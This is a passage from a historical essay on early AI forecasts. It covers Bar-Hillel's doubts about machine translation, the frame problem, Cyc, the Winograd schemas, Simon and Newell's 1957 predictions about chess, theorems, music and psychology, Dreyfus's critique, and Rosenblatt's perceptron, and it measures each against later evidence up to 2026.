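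These delays affected the cost. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, had given the example of a page that takes a human translator two hours to translate and each of a hundred scientists six minutes to read. If the machine's version takes each of them twelve minutes, it saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading. The committee calculated that human translation was cheaper once a document had more than twenty readers. It recommended tools for translators instead, such as the word lists that a West German military agency printed for each document. In trials there, translators who worked without the lists took 66 per cent longer on average.

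The report made one unfair comparison when it noted that the sentences from 1954 read better than the output of ten years later. They did, but Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that the demonstration system could handle only its own restricted sentences, whereas the later systems worked on text that nobody had prepared for them. He also questions the famous figure of $20 million in wasted public money, which included work on other subjects. He puts the true spending on American machine translation nearer to $12 million or $13 million.

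Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. Some of the decline came earlier. Georgetown received nothing after 1963 and Harvard's project closed in 1964, though the University of Texas carried on until 1975. Nelson (1967) still listed projects at Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The committee did not declare machine translation impossible, and it quoted Victor Yngve, the leader of the MIT group, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but only once a machine could "understand" the text.

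Narrower systems did become useful. From 1977 the Canadian government used a program called Météo to translate weather forecasts from English into French, and human translators handled the sentences it could not analyse. Météo covered only one subject and one pair of languages, so it met only part of Dostert's forecast. It also came 23 years after the forecast, which had allowed five years at most, a delay factor of 4.6.

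### Writing common sense down

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, had already proposed a way to supply the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought out of reach. "Programs with Common Sense", presented at Teddington in England in November 1958 and published in 1959, described a program called the Advice Taker, which people would improve by giving it facts instead of rewriting its code. McCarthy said a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows.

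His example was getting to the airport. The program starts with the premises that it is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. Other premises state that one can walk between places within the home and drive between places within the county, provided one is at the car. Its goal is to be at the airport. It deduces that walking from the desk to the car makes driving possible, and that driving leads to the airport. The conclusion is an instruction to walk to the car.

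Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas, which I. J. Good had recently proposed founding. He added that even in the airport example there was an enormous gap between the plan and its execution. The example leaves out nearly everything that could go wrong, such as the car having a flat battery or someone having borrowed it. If the rule for driving has to exclude every such case, the list of exceptions is endless. Researchers later named this the qualification problem.

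McCarthy and the British researcher Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose a program is given the facts that John's toy box is red and in the playpen and that John is in the kitchen, along with the rule that carrying an object to a place puts the object in that place. If someone then carries the box to the hall, the program can prove that the box is in the hall. It cannot prove that the box is still red or that John is still in the kitchen, because logic alone does not imply that things stay as they were.

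The programmer can add a rule that carrying an object does not change its colour, another that painting an object does not move it, and so on. With 50 kinds of action and 200 properties, this could take up to 10,000 rules about things that do not happen. Saying that an action changes only what its own rule mentions is not enough either, because the ball has also moved to the hall, which that rule does not mention.

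Researchers tried a general assumption that facts persist unless something changes them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this could fail, using an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The logic allows the expected story, in which the gun stays loaded and the man dies. It equally allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man lives, since each story contains one unexpected change. Raymond Reiter published a neater solution in 1991, which reduced the 10,000 rules to 200. He wrote one rule for each property, listing everything that could change it. For example, an object is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was already red and the action did not paint it another colour.

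Reiter's method works when the designer can list every action that matters, but it gives a machine in an ordinary house no way to tell which of its thousands of facts are worth checking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made fun of this problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that moving the battery will not change the colour of the walls.

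### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, set out to write the encyclopedia when he began the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, in 1984. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic, for instance that a person who dies stays dead. They planned to enter enough for the system to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

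Cyc took far more than the estimate. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, the total was about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The counts of assertions and rules are not strictly comparable, because an assertion can be simpler than a rule, but the labour alone was nearly six times the estimate. Cyc never became able to learn on its own from books.

Cyc could make inferences that a keyword search could not. In one of Lenat's examples, a user asks for pictures of happy people and the system finds one whose caption describes a man watching his daughter take her first step. Cyc infers this from the facts that parents love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Companies and government agencies paid for such uses, including a system that helped doctors at the Cleveland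 Clinic find patients for research. It is hard to tell how far this ability extended. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two critics of current AI who take research on common sense seriously, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

Cyc's record supports Bar-Hillel's view that nobody could finish the encyclopedia by hand, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire the knowledge some other way.

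### Learning from text

The other way came from translation research around 1990, when Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM returned to Weaver's idea of treating foreign text as English in code. Given a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximizes P(e) × P(f | e). The first term is the probability of e occurring in English, and the second is the probability of f as a translation of e. The program estimated both by counting words and their pairings in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, so researchers no longer had to write tags for individual words such as "nauka".

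Bar-Hillel had warned against this approach in his survey, urging the field "never [to] let the machine make decisions by itself on purely frequential reasons". Systems like IBM's nonetheless became the standard, and Google opened one to the public in 2006. In 2016 Google replaced it with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. Its researchers reported that the change cut errors by about 60 per cent on simple sentences. In 2017 another Google team designed the transformer, a network that weighs every word in a passage against every other, and tested it first on translation. Developers then trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, which produced the large language models behind today's chatbots.

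By then researchers had a test for the kind of knowledge that the pen sentence needs. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

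The answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, although the sentences are otherwise identical. As with the inkstand, noticing which words occur together should not be enough to answer correctly. At the first public contest, in New York in 2016, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, while guessing would have scored about 45 per cent.

Language models learned to answer Winograd schema questions without a special theory of sizes. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and used a model to calculate which version was more probable. Their method answered about 64 per cent of a collection of 273 questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 per cent in February 2019. Later that year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90 per cent with a model first trained on tens of thousands of similar questions.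 People score between 92 and 100 per cent. In 2023 Levesque's collaborators Davis and Leora Morgenstern, with Marcus and others, published a review titled "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge".

They did not conclude that the models had common sense. Some of the questions had leaked into the training text, and others could be answered from word associations that the designers had missed. The scoring also mattered. A program that guesses gets half of the single questions right but only a quarter of the pairs. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that when that year's models had to answer both halves of a pair, without training on similar questions, their scores fell close to chance. A high score on any test of this kind may come from shortcuts, but that is less likely when newer models also do well on fresh questions.

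### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best regular evidence on translation comes from the annual contest of the Conference on Machine Translation, in which people who know both languages grade the output. In 2024 a general-purpose language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best in nine of the eleven language pairs. For 2025 Tom Kocmi and the other organisers chose harder texts, because the old ones had become too easy to show differences between the systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the pairs that people graded.

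Whether machine translation seems equal to human translation depends on how much text the judges see. Microsoft claimed parity for Chinese-to-English news in 2018. Samuel Läubli and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges, who showed no clear preference when they saw single sentences but preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. Today's models can process whole documents, which removes part of that handicap, but literature is still difficult. Ran Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that professional translations of literary passages were better than those of every system they tried, and that the models translated more literally. Quality is also lower for languages with little text online.

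Tests of common sense now use questions designed to mislead. One question in SimpleBench, a test from the YouTube channel AI Explained, describes someone dropping ice cubes into a frying pan while an egg cooks, and asks how many whole cubes are left after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the question includes numbers that suggest a calculation. A small group of people averaged 84 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 42 per cent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76 per cent in November 2025.

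In February 2026, a question that would have fitted in McCarthy's paper spread online. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The Swedish company Opper tested 53 models on it, and most recommended walking on the first try, which would leave the car at home. A few answered correctly every time, so the technology could supply the necessary knowledge, but many models did not apply it when the short distance suggested walking. In a survey of 10,000 people, nearly three in ten also chose to walk.

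Researchers also disagree about whether a right answer shows understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words refer to. Others reply that understanding means using knowledge correctly in new situations, and that models increasingly do this. When Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers in 2022, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Better test scores cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the scores measure.

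### What survived of Bar-Hillel's argument

Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. No one has found a rule of grammar that identifies "playpen" as the right meaning, and the systems that now choose it were trained on far more than a dictionary. But he was wrong that no imaginable program could make the choice. Current language models translate his sentence correctly. That alone proves little, because the sentence is famous and appears in their training text, but they also handle many new sentences with the same difficulty.

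Bar-Hillel drew too sharp a line between the words on the page and knowledge of the world. People who write about toy boxes and playpens know how big they are, so they write about putting boxes in playpens, and pens in boxes and pockets. One short paragraph contains too few of these traces to help a machine, but a program can learn a great deal about sizes from billions of pages, even if nobody writes the sizes down. The endless facts that follow from knowing there are eight chairs in a room were no obstacle either, because a model does not have to store each one.

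In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) says that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or some combination of the two. The combination proved right. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Smaller models also translate well, so less storage would have been enough. In the 1960 survey he repeated that machines unable to learn would never translate consistently well, but two years later he dismissed work on learning machines for translation as "premature" at best.

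He warned that smooth but unreliable output was more dangerous than rough output because readers would have no clue that anything was wrong, and the warning still applies. Errors from the systems of 1966, such as "maritime piglets", were easy to spot. Modern systems make far fewer mistakes, but they make them in fluent prose. The human editor he recommended is therefore still needed where a mistake could do harm. A 2024 US health department rule requires hospitals and insurers to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical documents.

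## Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions, 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the same city. He had written the speech with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. When it appeared in print, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, called the content a joint product, although only Simon had spoken. They predicted that within ten years:

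1. a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or else "of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

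The deadline was therefore November 1967. Later writers often date the speech to 1956 or 1958, which moves the deadline by a year. The blog Conversable Economist, which reprints long extracts, cuts off the fourth prediction after "qualitative statements". Without the missing words, almost any theory in psychology would satisfy it.

In the best-known sentence of the speech, which gave no deadline, Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, finds it unclear what Simon meant by this. Simon made a separate forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years.

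The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. Simon and Newell (1958) wrote in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* that he thought the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

### The evidence in 1957

In the speech, Simon and Newell divided problems into two kinds. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known, practicable method. All other problems are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words rather than numbers, and someone judging an educational system has no agreed measure of quality. Many other practical problems have no known method that a computer could finish in a practical amount of time. They thought that most important business decisions were ill-structured, and that computers could now begin to tackle them with heuristics, or rules of thumb.

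This definition put very different problems in the same class. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so it is ill-structured only because no computer can calculate every line of play. People may not agree on what a good sick-leave policy would be. A program that played chess well would show that heuristics could cope with a huge number of possibilities, but not how to handle a vague goal.

The strongest evidence was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND. Simon worked through its steps by hand on 15 December 1955, and a computer running the program produced its first proof on 9 August 1956 (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). The program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

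Simon (1997) explains in *Allen Newell* that the program worked backwards from the theorem to the axioms. The first theorem it proved, 2.01, is that if a statement p implies its own denial, then p is false. One axiom is that "A or A" implies A. Replacing A with "not-p" gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

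When substitution failed, the program looked for an easier problem. To prove B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. Each step might offer many candidates, and each candidate might lead to many more, so the program used heuristics to choose which to try. With this method, called heuristic search, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Chauvet (2018) writes in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that people found its proof of theorem 2.85 more elegant than the one Whitehead and Russell had published.

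These theorems could also be proved without heuristics, because in this simple branch of logic a computer can try every combination of true and false. Theorem 2.01 has only two cases. If p is true, "p implies not-p" is false, and a false statement implies anything. If p is false, not-p is true, and anything implies a true statement. Dreyfus (1965) points out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that a program by the logician Hao Wang used a systematic method to prove all 52 theorems in under five minutes. The Logic Theorist was still interesting as a model of how people look for proofs, but its results gave little evidence about theorems for which no such method exists.

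Simon warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". The others he listed included one that learned to distinguish the letters O and A, one that designed small electric motors, Samuel's checkers program, and several that could play chess at a basic level. He also mentioned the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

### Chess and the combinatorial explosion

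A chess program examines each legal move, each reply, and so on, then scores the positions it reaches. The number of lines of play multiplies with each additional half-move, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead ten half-moves, five by each player, produces 35¹⁰ lines, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵.

A program can cut the number of lines it examines by ignoring moves that look bad. Alex Bernstein's program at IBM, which played full games in 1957, considered only the seven most plausible moves in each position. Over four half-moves it examined 2,401 lines (7⁴) instead of about 1.5 million. But if the best move was not among the seven, the program could not find it.

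Alpha-beta pruning cuts the number without this risk. Suppose a program calculates that moving its knight leads to an even game. It then examines a bishop move and finds that the opponent can reply by winning its queen. It can skip the opponent's other replies, because the bishop move is already worse than the knight move. The program still chooses the same move as a full search would.

The saving is largest if the program looks at the best moves first. At every second level, it then needs to examine only the move that refutes the opponent's choice. Searching ten half-moves ahead takes 35⁵ + 35⁵ − 1 lines, or about 10⁸, roughly 26 million times fewer than before. Real savings are smaller because perfect ordering would require identifying the best moves before the search. Newell, Shaw and Simon used a form of the technique in their own chess program. But in a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming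 wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, McCarthy says that Turing, Shannon and Bernstein had all missed it.

The chess programs of 1957 gave little reason to expect a champion. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. Dreyfus reports that the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Hans Berliner, a strong player who later studied at Carnegie, recalled laughing at the prediction because he saw nothing in their articles that could play at master level. Other people took the program's reputation on trust. Newell, Shaw and Simon had called it good in the opening, and in 1959 Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could match the textbook replies to a master's moves into the middle game.

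The best chess program at the deadline was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt and colleagues wrote at MIT. It entered ordinary tournaments in 1967 and earned a rating of around 1,500, the level of a club player, while masters start at 2,200. It was far too weak to take the title from the world champion, Tigran Petrosian, even if the rules allowed it to compete.

By a common estimate, Mac Hack examined about ten positions a second, so it would have needed about four months per move to search even the 10⁸ lines left by perfect pruning. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions a second, enough to search the same lines in about half a second. Without pruning, it would have needed more than five months.

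Deep Blue was thus about 20 million times faster than Mac Hack. Even with perfect pruning, each further half-move multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35, so the extra speed allows a machine to search only nine or ten half-moves deeper. Engineers would have had to double the speed about every five months to achieve that increase in speed in ten years instead of thirty.

Simon and Newell did not expect to need so much speed. They believed that a human player considers well under a hundred positions before choosing a move, and they hoped to find the heuristics that select those positions. Nobody had found them by 1967, and programmers later had more success with wider searches. In his history of computer chess, published in a book introduced by Thompson (1990), T. A. Marsland writes that the program Cray Blitz stopped discarding moves on a quick judgment once it had a fast enough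 computer. He also considers the program Belle's 1980 playoff win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search could more than make up for missing knowledge.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true, four times as long as predicted. Deep Blue did not hold the official title, but the 1957 wording allowed for that. For anyone who wants more than one narrow win, a safer date is 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2.

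Other researchers made a similar mistake after Simon's deadline had passed. In 1968 the Scottish chess player David Levy bet John McCarthy and the British researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, later joined the bet against him. Levy won the bet in 1978. In December 1989, he lost all four games of a match to the program Deep Thought.

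Chess mattered so much to these researchers because some thought it would reveal the general principles of intelligence, but it did not. In 1990, when a computer chess champion seemed near, Thompson was already hoping that Go might give AI the simple test case that chess had not.

### The important new theorem

The prediction about mathematics had also failed by 1967. In 1960, Herbert Gelernter of IBM made a shorter-term forecast based on his geometry program. He wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so in 1963.

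Gelernter's program shows how easily people overestimated such results. It proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Given AB = AC, the program compared triangle ABC with the same triangle read as ACB. Their sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Dreyfus found that this proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300, but the cyberneticist Ashby had written that the greatest mathematicians missed it for 2,000 years.

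The nearest thing to a success came in 1969, just after the deadline. James Guard and colleagues reported that a program working with a human mathematician had produced a minor lemma that settled an open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove a much more important theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map. They found a way to reduce the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and the computer checked them, which no person could have finished by hand. This was a computer-assisted proof, since people had found the argument.

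William McCune's program EQP came closer to Simon's wording in October 1996. In 1933 Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" do not matter. Writing "or" as + and "not" as n, the third is:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, had failed to answer the question. After about eight days of searching, EQP found a proof that people could check by hand. McCune had given it a target that the mathematician Steve Winker had already shown would be enough, but the program found the missing argument itself. The question came from people, and the answer had little effect on the rest of mathematics. If the result counts as important, the delay factor is 3.9.

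Language models have since made it harder to say what a machine has discovered. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, but the organisers already had the answers. That October an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. He withdrew the claim because the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

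A stronger case followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 produced an argument for another of Erdős's questions, problem 728. A second AI system, Aristotle, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, though he noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods.

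Lean can confirm that a proof is valid for the statement entered, but mathematicians still have to check that this is the statement they meant, search for earlier proofs and decide whether the result matters. More ambitious claims followed later in 2026, and specialists also need to check the reasoning in those without a formal proof. If Simon's prediction requires a machine to discover and prove a theorem that mathematicians consider important, it took at least 69 years instead of ten, a delay factor of 6.9 or more.

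### Music that critics would admire

Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed the ILLIAC to write a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, in 1956 and 1957. For the parts in the style of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina, the computer generated notes at random and rejected those that broke the rules of counterpoint, which govern how melodies fit together. The rules prevented mistakes but gave the program no basis for choosing between correct melodies. A "competent judge" assured Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting, a much weaker claim than the "considerable aesthetic value" he and Newell had predicted.

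In 1967 critics still discussed computer music mainly as an experiment, so there is no good case that the prediction came true on time. The composer David Cope later wrote a program that analysed a composer's works and recombined their patterns into new pieces. At a concert at the University of Oregon in 1997, most of the audience mistook its imitation of Bach for real Bach. If the audience can stand in for the critics and imitating Bach counts as writing music of value, the delay factor is 4.

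Software can now turn a sentence of instructions into a finished song. When the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos tested 9,000 people in 2025, 97 per cent could not reliably tell such songs from human ones. This is good evidence that computers can write competent popular music, but it does not settle the prediction, because Simon named critics as the judges and most human songs do not impress them. He also did not say how many critics had to agree.

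### Psychology as programs

The fourth prediction came out of Newell and Simon's own research. They asked volunteers to think aloud while solving logic problems. In the summer of 1957, they got the idea of means-ends analysis from one volunteer's record. In means-ends analysis, a person compares the present situation with the goal and chooses an action that reduces a difference between them. Newell and Simon built this into a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) and compared its steps with what people said.

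In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how well a person solves problems, explain the processes involved and account for whatever else happens along the way. A computer program is attractive for this because it must specify every step. If the theory omits something essential, the program stops or goes wrong.

GPS matched some parts of the records well but not others. Once, the volunteer realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression, and went back to correct himself. The program applied the rule to its current expression, and Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in the program corresponded to the correction. They thought a little "hindsight" would fix this. Dreyfus replied that the volunteer must have had some way of knowing which past step to revisit, since checking all of them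 each time would overwhelm the program.

By 1967 many psychologists described memory and attention in terms borrowed from computers, such as storage and retrieval. But few of their theories were programs or statements about programs, and theories of personality or social behaviour hardly ever were. Simon and Newell had predicted that "most theories in psychology" would take one of these forms by then, so the prediction failed. Computer models are now common in research on learning and decisions, but most psychological theories are still verbal claims that researchers test with statistics.

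In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than nearly all the specialised models they compared it with. But the model's billions of weights do not explain why people choose as they do, so it meets only the first of the aims Newell and colleagues set for a theory.

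### Dreyfus against the programs

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. Brey (2001) says that RAND hired Hubert to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. In his 1965 report, Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy because he thought early success had persuaded researchers they were approaching a goal their methods could never reach. He wrote that, by their definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed to be on his way to the moon.

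Dreyfus's best example came from chess. Simon had quoted a player who first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and said that programs could do only the second. He argued that the player noticed the rook because the whole position made that part of the board look promising, not from checking every piece.

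Dreyfus also thought that people tolerate ambiguity in a way a digital computer cannot. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether either side can force checkmate. A programmer who tries to define "danger" must define these too, and some of their definitions will refer back to danger. Dreyfus concluded that the program must use either a crude definition or a circular one, whereas a person makes the idea only as precise as the position requires.

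He argued that outside games, the number of facts that might matter has no limit. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past races, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A computer cannot examine every such possibility, and if it leaves some out, it may miss the one that decides the race.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered that human gamblers miss the goldenrod too. Dreyfus had shown that a computer could not be infallible, but wrote as if he had shown that it could not match a person. Papert also found a numerical error in Dreyfus's claim that a checkers program can explore all possibilities twenty moves ahead. Even with only five choices at each step, there would be 5²⁰ lines, or about 95 trillion. At a million lines a second, one move would take three years.

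Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus never asked what a larger computer could do. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's account of computing had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had treated the failures of a few small, badly debugged programs as evidence about all digital computers. This objection looks stronger since Deep Blue, which used its speed to do much of what Dreyfus had thought would need human insight.

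Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game along with his 1965 sentence that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested, correctly, that the sentence described the programs of the time and was not a prediction. But he had also used those programs to argue that AI was close to a boundary, and his loss was evidence that the boundary was further off than he thought. It was not evidence that Simon's forecast was sound, because Dreyfus was an amateur.

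Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report half a century later and found its criticism of 1960s AI "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He presents this as an impression formed with hindsight and does not argue it point by point. He also thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic AI methods of the time.

That reading supports Dreyfus on language and vision, where the great advances came after researchers stopped writing most of the rules by hand and trained neural networks on examples. However, those networks run on digital computers, and Dreyfus's claim was about the machine as well as the programming. In a later article that Papert quotes, he says that intelligent behaviour is beyond the digital computer, which he calls the only general-purpose machine anyone could then conceive.

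Even on the narrower reading, Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Deep Blue scored positions using definitions its programmers had fixed in advance, but it searched enough positions to beat the champion anyway. Dreyfus had put chess and Go in the same class of "uncomputable" games, in which he expected computers to make only limited progress. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. It used a neural network to pick out promising moves and then searched ahead from them, which resembles Dreyfus's zeroing in followed by counting out. He had therefore identified something the early programs lacked, but he was wrong that a digital computer could not do it.

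Research by psychologists at Carnegie also supported his view of human players. Berliner recalled that strong players in these studies could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for two seconds. When they misplaced a bishop, they usually left it on the same important diagonal, so they seemed to remember what the pieces were doing as well as where they stood. Simon was among those who interpreted these results.

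### Simon's verdict in 1998

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons.

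None of the four predictions had come true by November 1967. By the time Simon wrote the email, Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, EQP had solved the Robbins problem and Cope's program had fooled an audience, so he could argue that three had come true if he ignored the deadline. But the ten years were part of each prediction. Without them, the forecast was only that computers would eventually do these things, which many people who laughed at it in 1957 could have accepted.

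Simon gave Berliner a different defence. He said that such predictions were important to science because they motivated researchers to pursue a goal, and he cited Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. The chess prediction may well have done this. Berliner thought it likely that without people such as Simon, no one would have tried to make a program play chess in the human style. But a forecast can inspire useful work and still be wrong, and Simon and Newell presented the four predictions in the speech as what they expected to happen.

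The reasons Simon still defended are also open to doubt. In 1957 he argued from programs that used a few well-chosen heuristics, as he believed people did, but Deep Blue won by examining millions of positions that a person would never have considered.

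## The perceptron and the machine that would learn by itself, 1958

Simon and Newell had to write out the rules their programs followed. Frank Rosenblatt, a 29-year-old psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted a machine that began without such rules and learned from examples. On 7 July 1958, less than eight months after Simon's speech in Pittsburgh, Rosenblatt showed reporters an early version, which he called a perceptron. It sorted images into classes and adjusted the strength of its own connections as it practised.

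### The Navy's demonstration

The Office of Naval Research paid for Rosenblatt's work and held the event at the US Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. No perceptron existed yet, so the bureau's IBM 704 computer simulated one. As Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) describe in *perceptron*, Rosenblatt's team fed in punched cards with a square on either the left or right half, and the program had to give the two groups different labels. According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, it learned the difference after 30 or 40 examples and was then 97 per cent consistent over 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported 50 examples.

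A programmer could have solved the task in a few lines of code by counting the marks on each half of the card. The demonstration was interesting because nobody had given the program that rule.

The next day the *Times* printed a wire-service story on page 25. It opened by saying that the Navy expected the machine to one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Later writers often attribute this sentence to Rosenblatt, but the story attributed a weaker claim to him, that engineers could "in principle" build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. The story also said "it was predicted", without naming a source, that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech.

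In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) complained that newspapers had covered the 1958 announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about the headline was fair, but much of what the newspapers printed came from him. In an article for his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that science fiction had long imagined machines with human qualities and that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine". It would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". A reporter repeated Rosenblatt's claim in nearly the same words in the *Monitor*, although Dobson and Mosteirin treat them as the reporter's mistake.

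The article also contains most of the predictions. Rosenblatt wrote that a perceptron could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed automatic speech translation one stage further on, perhaps with a digital computer to handle the grammar. He thought perceptrons might also find and summarise scientific literature. In the more distant future, they might fly and land aircraft, or travel on spacecraft and describe what they found.

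He was more careful about dates. He expected a working model within a year but no practical applications "in the immediate future", and he said the next stage might take "two years or ten years". He answered "Love. Hope. Despair." when *The New Yorker* asked him that December what the perceptron could not do.

### The Mark I

The working model was the Mark I Perceptron. Its operators' manual, by Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, is dated February 1960, so the machine was not far behind schedule. It had three layers of units:

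- A camera held a grid of 20 by 20 photocells, which were on or off depending on the light.
- Up to 512 association units received signals from the photocells through effectively random wiring. Each switched on when its inputs passed a threshold.
- Eight response units added up the signals from the association units and gave the answer.

The machine learned by changing only its last set of connections. Each association unit stored the strength of its output as the position of an electrical control, which a small motor turned. To erase what the machine had learned, an operator started the motors and waited about ten minutes for them to stop. The random wiring between the photocells and the association units stayed the same unless someone moved the plugs.

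In the original scheme, a unit grew stronger when it was active, while the experimenter forced the machine to give the right answer. For a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, Rosenblatt calculated a 92 per cent chance of naming a familiar shape correctly and an 85 per cent chance with a new one. The second figure mattered more because it meant the machine would do more than memorise. But with unlimited practice both figures would settle at 88.7 per cent, so this scheme would never have eliminated errors.

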